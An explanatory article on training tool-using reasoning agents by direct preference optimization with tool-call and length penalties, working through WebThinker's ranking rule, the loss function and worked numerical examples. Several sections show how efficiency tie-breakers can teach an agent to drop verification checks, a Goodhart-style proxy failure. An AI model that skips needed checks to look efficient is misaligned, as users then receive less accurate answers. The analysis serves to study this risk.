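# Tool-call and length penalties in training reasoning agents from preferences

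## How an agent learns from comparisons of its own attempts

A reasoning agent is a language model that works through a task in writing and sends requests, known as tool calls, to outside programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers can improve an agent by letting it attempt the same task several times, comparing the attempts, and training it to produce more attempts like the better ones. They normally judge attempts by correctness. Among correct attempts, some developers also favour the one with fewer tool calls (a tool-call penalty) or shorter written reasoning (a length penalty). Both penalties aim to make the agent cheaper and faster to run, but they can also teach it to skip work that its answers depended on.

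### One question, start to finish

*WebThinker* (Li, Jin et al., 2025) describes a web-research agent whose training includes both tool-call and length penalties. The agent runs on QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model. In one worked example, taken from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, the agent must identify the species of fish that *Finding Nemo* made popular as a pet. It must then give the five-digit zip code of each place where, according to the US Geological Survey, people found that fish as a non-native species before 2020.

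Before searching, the agent writes that Nemo is a clownfish, *Amphiprion ocellaris*, and that the Survey keeps a database of non-native aquatic species. It then writes a search query between two special markers. At the closing marker, the software pauses the model, runs the search, fetches the top ten pages and passes them to a helper process, which can search further or click links before it returns a summary. The software inserts that summary into the text, and the model continues writing.

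The summary lists one documented sighting, at Fred Howard Park in Pinellas County, Florida, in 2018, but gives no zip code. The agent searches again and finds that the park is in Tarpon Springs, zip code 34689. It now has its answer, but it searches a third time, repeating its first query in slightly different words "to be absolutely sure" that it has missed no other location. This search returns the same sighting, and the agent correctly answers 34689.

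A trajectory is the complete record of such an attempt, including the reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the final answer. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before and between its actions. The third search is a checking call, a tool call made to confirm or refute an answer the agent already has.

### From attempts to preference pairs

A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same question produce different trajectories. To build training data, Li and colleagues drew about 3,000 questions from five collections of science, mathematics and web-research problems. They discarded every question that QwQ-32B answered correctly without searching, and had the agent attempt each remaining question three times.

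A person or program must then grade the attempts. If a question has a known reference answer, the grader can simply compare the agent's answer with it. In their benchmark tests, Li and colleagues gave a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and asked it to reply "Correct" or "Incorrect". Using a model avoids marking an answer wrong because of capital letters or formatting. However, the grader's instructions don't include the agent's searches, so a lucky guess gets the same mark as a well-researched answer.

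An agent might make three attempts at a question like the clownfish one. One attempt finds the right zip code in two searches, another finds it in three because it includes a check, and the last ends with the wrong zip code. WebThinker's rule ranks attempts by correctness first, then by fewer tool calls, then by shorter reasoning. Both correct attempts therefore rank above the wrong one, and the correct attempt with two searches ranks above the one with three. Each of these three comparisons becomes a preference pair, which consists of two trajectories for the same task, one labeled preferred and the other dispreferred. An efficiency pair is a preference pair in which both answers are correct, so the label depends on tool calls or length.

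### The loss function

WebThinker learns from its pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shortcut that needs no separate reward model. In the established procedure, developers first trained a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward.

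The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reinforcement-learning stage looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a charge, of strength β, for drifting away from the model that training started with. Rafailov and colleagues use the known solution to that problem and rearrange it so that the reward stands alone:

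$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains nothing except the probabilities that two language models assign to the two responses. The formula is easier to read with a shorthand, h, for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far training has raised or lowered its probability:

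$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the task, y_w the preferred trajectory and y_l the dispreferred one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters θ, writes y in response to x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over the pairs in the dataset 𝒟. For an agent, the log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, each conditional on everything before it, including search results.

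A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends starting around 1, although its sample job uses 0.1.

Take β = 0.1 and the efficiency pair from above. Suppose the frozen copy gives the two-search trajectory a log-probability of −120 and the three-search trajectory −150. (Any particular long text is very improbable, so large negative numbers are normal.) After some training, the model gives them −116 and −156. The two log-ratios are then +4 and −6, and the loss for this pair, with natural logarithms, is

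$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times 4 - 0.1 \times (-6)\big) = -\log \sigma(1.0) = -\log 0.731 \approx 0.313$$

Before the first update, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training had moved the probabilities the wrong way, giving log-ratios of −4 and +6, the loss would be 1.313.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the dispreferred one, with more weight on pairs the model orders poorly. In the example, the weight is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.27 once the loss has reached 0.313, and would be 0.73 in the case that went wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. Their experiments covered film-review sentiment, summaries of forum posts and single replies in a dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters and no tools.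 WebThinker applies the same formula to trajectories of up to 32,768 tokens.

### Scores instead of comparisons

The main alternative is online reinforcement learning. The model produces new attempts throughout training, a grader gives each one a numerical score, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI recommends its version of this method for tasks with measurable feedback, and DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness. WebThinker's questions have reference answers, so by that advice numerical scores would suit them at least as well as DPO.

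If a developer awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two-search and three-search attempts score the same. To favour the one with fewer searches, the developer has to decide how many points to deduct per search. Ranking the attempts avoids that decision, but a ranked pair records only which attempt is preferred, so its label is the same whether that attempt saved one search or ten.

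Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which become outdated as the model changes. WebThinker partly fixes this by working in rounds. After training on one set of pairs, the updated model attempts the tasks again, the rule ranks the new attempts, and the updated model becomes the new reference model. Li and colleagues ran two such rounds. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 45.4%, against 43.2% with offline DPO and 42.1% with no training. They call the method online DPO, but it still learns from pairs, not from numerical rewards for individual attempts.

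### Why developers want fewer calls

The most obvious reason to penalize tool calls is money. A language model's only memory between calls is the text in its context, so it processes the whole history again after each result. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens over ten rounds and 210,000 over twenty, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the number of tokens processed.

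Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the token use and cost of eight models fixing real software bugs in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* The agents used about a thousand times as many tokens as models that only chatted or reasoned about code. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with providers' discount for recently processed text.

On long office tasks, even a single run can cost a noticeable amount. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a benchmarking firm's report from July, that model at its maximum effort setting averaged $17.79, 36 minutes and 103 turns per task. The tasks come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a set of 91 assignments in which an agent must produce work such as spreadsheets and memos from thousands of project files. Two effort settings lower, the averages fell to $10.41 and 26 minutes, but the model's rating also fell,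 from 1720 to 1606.

An agent that makes needless searches may also run out of space before it answers. A model's context window limits how much text it can process at once, and developers often set tighter limits. WebThinker, for example, stops at 81,920 tokens.

Much of this token use looks wasteful. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on the same fault, accuracy rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the next, then levelled off. The runs that used the most tokens kept reopening and re-editing the same files. In several of the models that used more tokens, about half of all file operations were repeats. Token use can also be reduced without training. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that, for some coding tasks, a more careful description of the job reduces it substantially.

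### When the count parts from the goal

Developers want an agent to do enough searching and checking for the evidence to support its answer. A program can't simply count whether the agent has done enough, so developers use the number of tool calls and tokens as a proxy. This works well as long as training removes only useless calls. But training reinforces any habit that lowers the count, and skipping a needed check lowers it as much as skipping a pointless one. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people start to optimize it.

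The clownfish run shows how hard it is to tell a needless search from a useful one. Its third search changed nothing, and the first summary had already described the sighting as the only one. But the question allowed for several zip codes, and the repeat search might have found a second park if the first had overlooked one. The search count is three either way, and the agent cannot know whether the third search will help until it has run it.

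Correctness is also a stand-in, since a right answer can come from a guess. Li and colleagues made this less likely by discarding the questions that QwQ-32B could answer unaided, but one of their five collections consists of multiple-choice questions, where a guess will sometimes be right. If correct attempts with fewer calls rank higher, a lucky guess with no searches outranks a correct answer that the agent looked up.

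It was unclear from the start how vulnerable DPO in particular is to this kind of failure. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight drop in performance late in one of their training runs, asked whether the model had begun to over-optimize its implicit reward, and left the question to future work.

Comparing finished models also doesn't show whether pressure to use fewer turns and tokens during training makes a model's work worse. Artificial Analysis reports in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per task on a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 45. Astra's rating on that benchmark was about 45 points lower than Sol's, but this may have nothing to do with the drop in turns. On the firm's general index, Astra tied for first place while writing about a third as many tokens as its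 rival. Isolating the effect would require a comparison that varies only that pressure and keeps the rest of the training fixed.

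## Correctness first, then fewer tool calls, then shorter reasoning

In WebThinker, the incentive to be efficient comes from the labels on the preference pairs. A program compares two attempts at the same question and either labels one preferred or discards the pair. Tool calls and length each decide a pair only when the criteria ranked above them do not.

### The rule, step by step

Li and colleagues apply the rule to every possible pairing of the attempts at a question. For a question with a reference answer, it runs as follows:

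1. If one attempt is correct and the other is wrong, prefer the correct one.
2. If both are wrong, make no pair.
3. If both are correct and one made fewer tool calls, prefer the one with fewer calls.
4. If both are correct and made the same number of calls, divide the length of the longer attempt by the length of the shorter. If the result is greater than a threshold, γ, prefer the shorter attempt.
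5. If the result is γ or less, make no pair.

The same rule fits in one formula. Let c be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, t the number of tool calls and ℓ the length. Attempt i beats attempt j if and only if one of three conditions holds:

$$i \succ j \iff \begin{cases} c_i = 1,\; c_j = 0, & \text{or} \\ c_i = c_j = 1,\; t_i < t_j, & \text{or} \\ c_i = c_j = 1,\; t_i = t_j,\; \ell_j / \ell_i > \gamma \end{cases}$$

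Li and colleagues require only that γ be greater than 1. They give no value for it in the paper or its appendices, so any worked example has to assume one.

The threshold keeps small differences in length out of the training data. Sampled text varies in length by chance, so a few extra sentences are weak evidence of waste. A difference of one tool call can also be an accident, for example when a badly phrased query forces the agent to search again. But the tool criterion has no threshold, so when two attempts are both correct, one with nineteen calls beats one with twenty. A single extra call to check the work is enough to make an attempt lose.

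The rule never ranks one failed attempt above another for making fewer tool calls. A wrong guess made without searching and a failure after ten searches don't form a preference pair. Any correct attempt is preferred to both, even if it took fifty calls, because making fewer calls can't compensate for a wrong answer.

A report has no single correct answer, so Li and colleagues compare two reports by quality. Two poor reports can still form a preference pair if one is better. They wrote the tool-call and length criteria for attempts that reach "the correct final answer", which suggests that neither criterion applies to reports.

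### Six attempts at one question

Suppose an agent attempts a question six times and γ is 1.5. Attempts A to D are correct, and E and F are wrong.

| Attempt | Answer | Tool calls | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 2 | 3,000 |
| B | correct | 2 | 5,000 |
| C | correct | 4 | 2,500 |
| D | correct | 2 | 3,600 |
| E | wrong | any | any |
| F | wrong | any | any |

Six attempts allow 15 comparisons. Each of the four correct attempts beats each of the two wrong ones, which gives eight correctness pairs. E against F gives nothing. That leaves six comparisons between correct attempts:

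| Comparison | Tool calls | Longer ÷ shorter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 and 4 | not needed | A preferred |
| B and C | 2 and 4 | not needed | B preferred |
| D and C | 2 and 4 | not needed | D preferred |
| A and B | 2 and 2 | 1.67 | A preferred |
| B and D | 2 and 2 | 1.39 | no pair |
| A and D | 2 and 2 | 1.20 | no pair |

The training set therefore gains 12 pairs from this question: eight that rest on correctness, three on tool calls and one on length.

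C is the shortest correct answer in the six-attempt example, but it loses all three of its comparisons with other correct attempts, including the one with B, which is twice as long. The labels are the same whether C's two extra calls were useless searches or checks on the answer. If they were checks, the data now contain three examples in which an attempt with checks loses to one without.

The choice of γ also changes how many length pairs the data contains. The three comparisons between A, B and D would produce three length pairs at 1.1, two at 1.3 and none at 2. At 1.5, A beats B but D ties with both, so the attempts can't be put in a single ranking and the program has to compare them pair by pair.

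How many pairs of each kind a question yields depends on how often the agent solves it. With n attempts, of which k are correct, there are k(n − k) correctness pairs and at most k(k − 1)/2 efficiency pairs. WebThinker's training used three attempts per question, which leaves four possibilities:

| Correct attempts out of 3 | Correctness pairs | Efficiency pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
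| 2 | 2 | up to 1 |
| 3 | 0 | up to 3 |

If the agent solves a question every time, that question can only help it learn to be more efficient. As the agent improves, it solves more of the training questions every time, so a growing share of its training signal is about efficiency.

### What the count leaves out

Li and colleagues compare the "total" number of tool calls, but their definition of the rule doesn't specify whether this includes searches and clicks by the agent's helper process, the Deep Web Explorer. If it doesn't, an attempt can appear to use few tool calls because the helper made most of them.

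Whether the total includes the helper's tool calls matters because the helper checks facts too. In one published example, it needs two deadlines for a medical conference. It finds a date for one of them, 22 November 2024, through a search, then opens the organizers' official guidelines to confirm it and finds the same date. If the helper's calls are included, opening the guidelines counts against the attempt.

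In another of their examples, a check helps in a way the agent did not plan. The question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions across many disciplines. It asks for the simplicial volume, a measure of topological complexity, of the product of two surfaces, one with 31 holes and one with 17. The agent remembers that a single surface with g holes has a simplicial volume of 4(g − 1), and searches to verify this. The search confirms the formula and also returns the fact that the volume of a product needs its own theorem. The agent searches for that theorem, finds that it must multiply the two volumes together and then by 3/2, and correctly answers 11,520.

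An agent that trusted its memory and multiplied the two volumes would have answered 7,680. The rule would then have favoured the attempt with the check, because only that attempt was correct. But an agent that went straight to the theorem for products would have reached 11,520 with one search, and the rule would have favoured that attempt instead. So whether the rule favours the attempt with the check depends on the attempt it is compared with.

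### Two rounds of training

Li and colleagues train the agent on these pairs in two rounds. The second round uses new attempts, new pairs and a new reference model.

At the start of round two, the reference model becomes a frozen copy of the agent trained in round one, so the log-ratios are zero again. The penalty for drifting now applies to the distance from that agent instead of the distance from QwQ-32B. Two rounds can therefore take the agent further from QwQ-32B than one round could with the same penalty.

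For efficiency, the rule's more important feature is that it sets no target number of calls. It only ranks correct attempts by which made fewer calls. Suppose the correct attempts at a question use three and four calls in the first round. The attempt with three calls wins. If training works and the next correct attempts use two and three calls, the attempt with three now loses. This can continue until the correct attempts all use the same number of calls, or until the attempts with fewer calls start to give wrong answers and so lose. But with only three attempts per question, a shortcut that fails one time in ten will often get through a round without failing.

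Training also has a length limit separate from γ. This limit is less than half the length the finished agent may write, so the training data cannot include the longest attempts in full.

### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues tested the agent on four benchmarks. GPQA consists of science questions at PhD level, and WebWalkerQA of questions whose answers lie several links deep in a website. The other two are GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

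| Version | GPQA | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.7 | 44.7 | 41.9 | 13.0 | 42.1 |
| Offline DPO | 69.2 | 45.6 | 44.0 | 14.2 | 43.2 |
| Online DPO, two rounds | 70.7 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 15.8 | 45.4 |

Li and colleagues give the last average as 45.4 in their table and 44.9 in their text. The four scores average 45.4, so 44.9 looks like a slip. They also report gains of 8.5% on GAIA and 21.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, but these are relative increases, equal to 3.8 and 2.8 percentage points.

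Online DPO gained about three times as much as offline DPO, and the three versions rank in the same order on every benchmark. This consistency is some evidence that the improvement is real, but the individual differences are small. On the 103 GAIA test questions, the trained agent answered 50 correctly and the untrained one answered 46. On GPQA, with 198 questions, the difference is also four questions. The standard error for a score near 45% on 103 questions is about five percentage points, which is more than the gain on GAIA.

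The evidence from WebWalkerQA is firmer, with about 31 more correct answers on 680 questions. But some of the training questions also came from WebWalkerQA, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar material. Li and colleagues report no error bars for any of these results, citing the cost of the experiments.

The scores by subject on Humanity's Last Exam are less consistent. Training raised accuracy in biology and medicine from 16.3% to 25.6% and lowered it in physics from 6.0% to 2.0%. With so few correct answers in each subject, these changes may be mostly due to chance.

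The tools made at least as much difference as the training. When Li and colleagues took away the helper's ability to click links, the average fell from 45.4% to 42.6%, almost to the level of the untrained agent. Removing the Deep Web Explorer altogether lowered it to 38.3%. Much of the agent's accuracy depends on how thorough its helper is, and the rule may count the helper's clicks against the agent. Removing a tool is much cruder than teaching an agent to use it sparingly, so these figures don't predict how the tool criterion affects accuracy.

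Li and colleagues repeated the training with the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They first taught these models to use the tools by training them on 7,800 attempts from the QwQ-32B agent, then applied the preference training. At every size, the agent did better than the same model answering directly or from a single batch of search results. These comparisons combine the effects of the tools, the imitation training and the preference pairs, so we can't tell from them how much the pairs contributed.

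### Reports, and the value of looking back

The same training barely changed the quality of the agent's reports. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, scored reports from five systems side by side, in random order, out of ten. The agent's average score rose from 8.0 to 8.1. Thoroughness rose from 8.2 to 8.4 and coherence from 7.8 to 7.9, while completeness fell from 8.4 to 8.3 and factuality stayed at 7.7. Li and colleagues think the untrained system was already writing good reports and had little room to improve.

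When writing a report, the agent has tools for reviewing its own work. A checking tool returns the outline of the draft so far, and an editing tool passes the agent's instructions to an assistant model, which revises the text. Li and colleagues measured how much these tools contribute by removing them, together, from the trained system:

| Version | Completeness | Thoroughness | Factuality | Coherence | Average |
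|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Without check and edit tools | 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

Coherence fell by a full point, the largest drop of the four, while the factuality score hardly changed. This fits what the tools do, since an outline's section titles can show a repeated or misplaced section but not a false statement. The factuality score is also a weak test of accuracy, because the judges' instructions included the question and the reports but no source pages to check the reports against.

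In this measurement, calls that added no new information still improved the work. A penalty on the number of tool calls would count against all of them. WebThinker's tool criterion probably didn't penalize them, if it covers only questions with a correct answer. A developer who extended the criterion to reports would penalize calls that raise coherence by a point.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the tool criterion or the length criterion. The untrained agent had neither, and Li and colleagues report no version trained on correctness pairs alone. The whole gain of 3.3 percentage points could come from the correctness pairs, with the efficiency pairs adding nothing or lowering accuracy. The efficiency pairs may also have helped, for instance by teaching the agent to avoid long, confused searches that use up its token limit.

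Li and colleagues also don't report, in the main text or the appendices, how many tool calls the agent made before and after training, so their results don't show whether the tool criterion reduced them. The number might have gone up. They trained on questions that QwQ-32B could not answer unaided, and the correct attempts at such questions may often be the ones that searched more. Correctness pairs would then push the agent towards more calls while the tool pairs pushed it towards fewer, and the net effect would depend on how many pairs of each kind there were and how strongly the loss responded to them.

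Four training runs on the same questions would separate these effects: one with correctness pairs only, one that adds the tool criterion, one that adds the length criterion, and one that adds both. A researcher would need to record accuracy, tool calls and length for each run. Checking calls would need a separate count, because a drop in total calls could mean either fewer wasted calls or fewer checks.

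## What the training loss learns from the ranking

Li and colleagues compare every pair of attempts on correctness first. The loss function then averages over all the pairs, with no term for the criterion that decided each one. At the start of training, DPO gives the same weight to a pair with one wrong answer as to a pair in which both answers are right and one attempt made an extra search. Training can therefore make the agent less accurate, even though correctness comes first in every comparison, if enough pairs favour attempts that skip the work correctness depends on.

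### How many pairs rest on efficiency

Efficiency pairs take over as the agent improves, and more attempts per question make the shift easier to see. With eight attempts instead of WebThinker's three, the counts are:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Correctness pairs | Efficiency pairs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 7 | 7 | 21 |
| 8 | 0 | 28 |

If each attempt is right with probability p, two attempts differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p) and are both right with probability p². Both being right is therefore the more likely case once p passes two thirds, and this threshold is about the same however many attempts the agent makes.

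Having more efficiency pairs than correctness pairs does no harm if the two kinds favor compatible behavior. For example, an agent can learn both to answer correctly and to stop running the same search twice. The two kinds conflict when a habit such as checking makes answers more accurate but requires more calls, because the correctness pairs then encourage the habit while the efficiency pairs discourage it.

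*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that pair counts can resolve such a conflict wrongly, even when the labels follow the true rewards. Its toy model chooses among three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If most of the pairs compare the first response with the third, the best fit raises the parameter. The trained model then favours the first response over the second, which is the best of the three, and earns a lower average reward than before training.

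On a new question, a language model has to rely on general tendencies, even though its billions of parameters could in principle let it learn a separate behavior for every training question. A tendency to stop at the first plausible answer affects both easy and hard questions.

### Guess or check

Suppose an agent can use two strategies on the same question. Under strategy G (guess), it gives its first answer unchecked and is right with probability g. Under strategy V (verify), it makes one more tool call to check the answer and is right with probability v. The agent tries each strategy once, and the rule compares the two attempts. The results below are calculated from the rule; Li and colleagues do not report measuring them.

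If G is right, it wins whatever V does. It wins on correctness if V is wrong, and on tool calls if V is right too. V wins only when it is right and G is wrong:

$$P(G\ \text{wins}) = g, \qquad P(V\ \text{wins}) = P(V\ \text{right and}\ G\ \text{wrong}) \le 1 - g$$

So when g is above one half, the unchecked answer wins most of the pairs, even if the check catches every error.

Take g = 0.60 and v = 0.95, and suppose that the two attempts succeed or fail independently:

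| Outcome | Probability | Correctness alone | With the tool-call tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.57 | no pair | G preferred |
| Only G right | 0.03 | G preferred | G preferred |
| Only V right | 0.38 | V preferred | V preferred |
| Both wrong | 0.02 | no pair | no pair |

On correctness alone, V is preferred by 0.38 to 0.03. The tie-breaker also gives G the 0.57 of cases in which both are right, so G is preferred by 0.60 to 0.38, even though it is wrong eight times as often as V.

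The formula that Rafailov and colleagues derived shows how far this could move the agent. If the model learns only which strategy to use, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted chance that G wins equals the share of pairs that G did win. That condition fixes the odds of G against V:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(G)}{\pi_\theta(V)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(G)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(V)} \times \left(\frac{P(G\ \text{wins})}{P(V\ \text{wins})}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

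For an agent that starts by checking half the time, this gives:

| Pairs used for training | β | Attempts with a check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 50% | 77.5% |
| Correctness only | 1 | 93% | 92.4% |
| Correctness only | 0.1 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| Correctness and tool calls | 1 | 39% | 73.6% |
| Correctness and tool calls | 0.1 | 1% | 60.4% |

A real training run may not reach this optimum, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. At β = 0.1, the formula raises 0.60/0.38, or about 1.6, to the tenth power, so even this small ratio produces a large number.

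A numerical reward would treat the same two strategies differently. Suppose that a correct answer adds 1 point and each tool call subtracts λ points. Setting aside the calls that both strategies make, G averages 0.60 and V averages 0.95 − λ, so V scores higher as long as λ is below 0.35. Some training methods rescale the scores within each group of attempts, which can change this threshold. The ranking has no λ, so it counts a pair that G wins by saving one call the same as a pair that V wins by avoiding a wrong answer.

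A developer could restore a trade-off between efficiency and correctness by giving efficiency pairs a smaller weight in the loss. If each efficiency pair counts as a fraction w of a correctness pair, V stays ahead as long as 0.03 + 0.57w is less than 0.38, so w must be below about 0.61.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a more general result. They treat a trained model as choosing among strategies it already has. For any method that learns only from rankings, there is some goal on which the trained model falls well short of the best it could have achieved, and the shortfall can grow with the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The strategies most at risk of being passed over do well across all questions taken together but often lose when compared one question at a time, as V does here.

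Zhao and colleagues put backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, in this class. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they found one correct answer with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro which was better. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. WebThinker's rule would also rank that answer higher every time the backtracking added a tool call.

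The theorem guarantees that bad cases exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. It also has a practical exception, since adding a small number of numerical scores to the rankings is enough to keep the shortfall within a constant factor.

### When dropping the check is the right lesson

Independence between the two attempts is the least important assumption in the guess-or-check calculation. Both attempts come from the same model, so they will tend to succeed on the same questions. In the extreme case, where V is right whenever G is right, V's share of wins falls from 0.38 to 0.35. In the opposite extreme, where V is right whenever G is wrong, V's share rises to 0.40, and G's share stays at 0.60 throughout.

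The calculation is more sensitive to the assumption that V always makes more calls. In practice, an unchecked attempt may waste several searches that a checked attempt avoids, and so make more calls overall. If V made fewer calls in about one in five of the cases where both strategies are right, the two would come out equal.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. With g = 0.30 and v = 0.60, V wins 42% of the pairs and G only 30%, so the rule encourages checking. As the agent's first answers improve, g rises and the preference can flip. WebThinker's filter against questions that need no search lowers g for answers from memory, but it has less effect on an agent that searches, finds an answer and stops. In the clownfish example, G would be the attempt that ended after the second search.

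The most important assumption is that the agent can't tell in advance which of its first answers are right. Suppose the agent already has the right answer to 60% of the training questions, and a check changes nothing on those. On the other 40%, its first answer is always wrong, and a check corrects it seven times out of eight. Overall, g is again 0.60 and v is 0.95.

If the agent can tell the two kinds of question apart, it can learn a different behavior for each. G wins every pair on questions the agent can answer correctly without checking, and V wins every decided pair on the others. The trained agent then still gets 95% of its answers right while checking 40% of them instead of all of them, which is the reduction the tool criterion is meant to produce.

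If the two kinds of question look alike to the agent, their pairs are pooled and G leads by 0.60 to 0.35. The agent learns to stop checking on both kinds, and its accuracy moves towards 60%. The data and labels are the same whether or not the agent can tell the questions apart. The outcome depends on whether the agent has a usable sign of its own uncertainty, and the rule neither measures nor rewards that.

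A well-learned habit can become harmful when the tasks change. An agent trained on tasks where unchecked answers are right 95% of the time loses little by skipping checks. If its users then bring questions on which unchecked answers are right 50% of the time and checked answers 90%, skipping checks lowers its accuracy by 40 percentage points.

### The label covers the whole attempt

The only waste in an efficiency pair may be one redundant search, but the label applies to the whole trajectory. DPO raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the preferred attempt, including its mistakes, and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the other, including its useful searches. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes this as coarse supervision, because every action in a trajectory gets the same signal regardless of what it contributed.

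Two things reduce the effect. If both attempts begin with identical text, the shared tokens appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancel. Useful searches also appear in both preferred and dispreferred attempts, so over many pairs the pushes on them partly average out. Redundant searches appear more often in dispreferred attempts, so training discourages them on net. But in an efficiency pair, a useful check adds an extra call just as a redundant search does, and the label does not distinguish between them.

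Researchers have studied this credit assignment problem mostly in online reinforcement learning, where every step in a failed attempt gets a negative score. *TAPO* (2026) describes a test for tool calls in failed attempts that match calls in successful ones. With a moderate threshold for a match, over half of the failed attempts contained tool calls that deserved some credit. *Every Step Counts* (2026) points out that, in agents that query databases, training also reinforces useless steps in successful attempts.

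The obvious remedy is to compare single actions. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) pairs an expert's action at a given point in a task with a different action that the model would probably have taken there. On a benchmark of simulated retail customer service, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded at 41.4% of tasks after this training. Its success rate after DPO on whole trajectories was 20.9%, about the same as after plain imitation of the expert, and the DPO results varied widely between runs. On a second benchmark of tool use, the gap was only 94.1% to 92.5%. The method also includes an imitation term and rewrites each action in several formats, so the pairing alone may not explain the difference.

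Assigning credit more precisely doesn't by itself protect useful checks. Suppose a developer splits the clownfish run once the agent has its zip code. One branch answers, the other searches again, and both are correct. The text before the split cancels out of the loss, so a tie-breaker that favors fewer tool calls trains the agent only on the decision to answer without checking.

A label that depends only on the outcome protects the check. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a method that splits attempts in this way, runs each branch to the end and keeps a pair only if one branch succeeds and the other fails. It then trains on the turns where the branches diverged. A needless check therefore produces no pair, and a check that catches an error produces a pair in its favour.

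### Longer attempts weigh more

DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in an attempt, so length affects the loss even when nobody intends it to. Suppose that training shifts the log-probability of every token by the same average amount, s. The difference between the two log-ratios is then

$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = s\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)$$

where ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the lengths of the preferred and dispreferred attempts. Take a preferred attempt of 3,000 tokens and a dispreferred one of 5,000, with s = −0.001. The log-ratios are −3 and −5, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. The model has made both attempts less likely and learned nothing about which parts of the longer one were redundant, but the loss has improved. If the longer attempt had been the preferred one, the same shift would have raised the loss to 0.798.

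This pattern appears in real training data. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plotted the DPO loss of 1,000 random pairs against the difference in length between the two responses. The loss was small when the preferred response was shorter and large when it was longer. Since DPO gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, training concentrated on pairs whose preferred response was longer, and the model became wordier.

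Lu, Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the opposite starting point in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024). They consider a preferred response whose tokens have mostly gained probability. A long response accumulates more of these gains, so DPO overestimates its quality and underestimates that of a good short response. The two accounts disagree about which pairs get the larger margin, probably because that depends on the sign of s in the equation above.

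Lu and colleagues trained on dialogue, summaries and general instructions, so their results may not carry over to agents that use tools. If they do, DPO would partly counteract a length penalty, because the pairs that favour short attempts would have disproportionately little influence. An attempt with fewer tool calls also may not be shorter. When the tool criterion prefers the longer of two attempts, as it did with B and C in the six-attempt example, the loss for that pair favours longer text.

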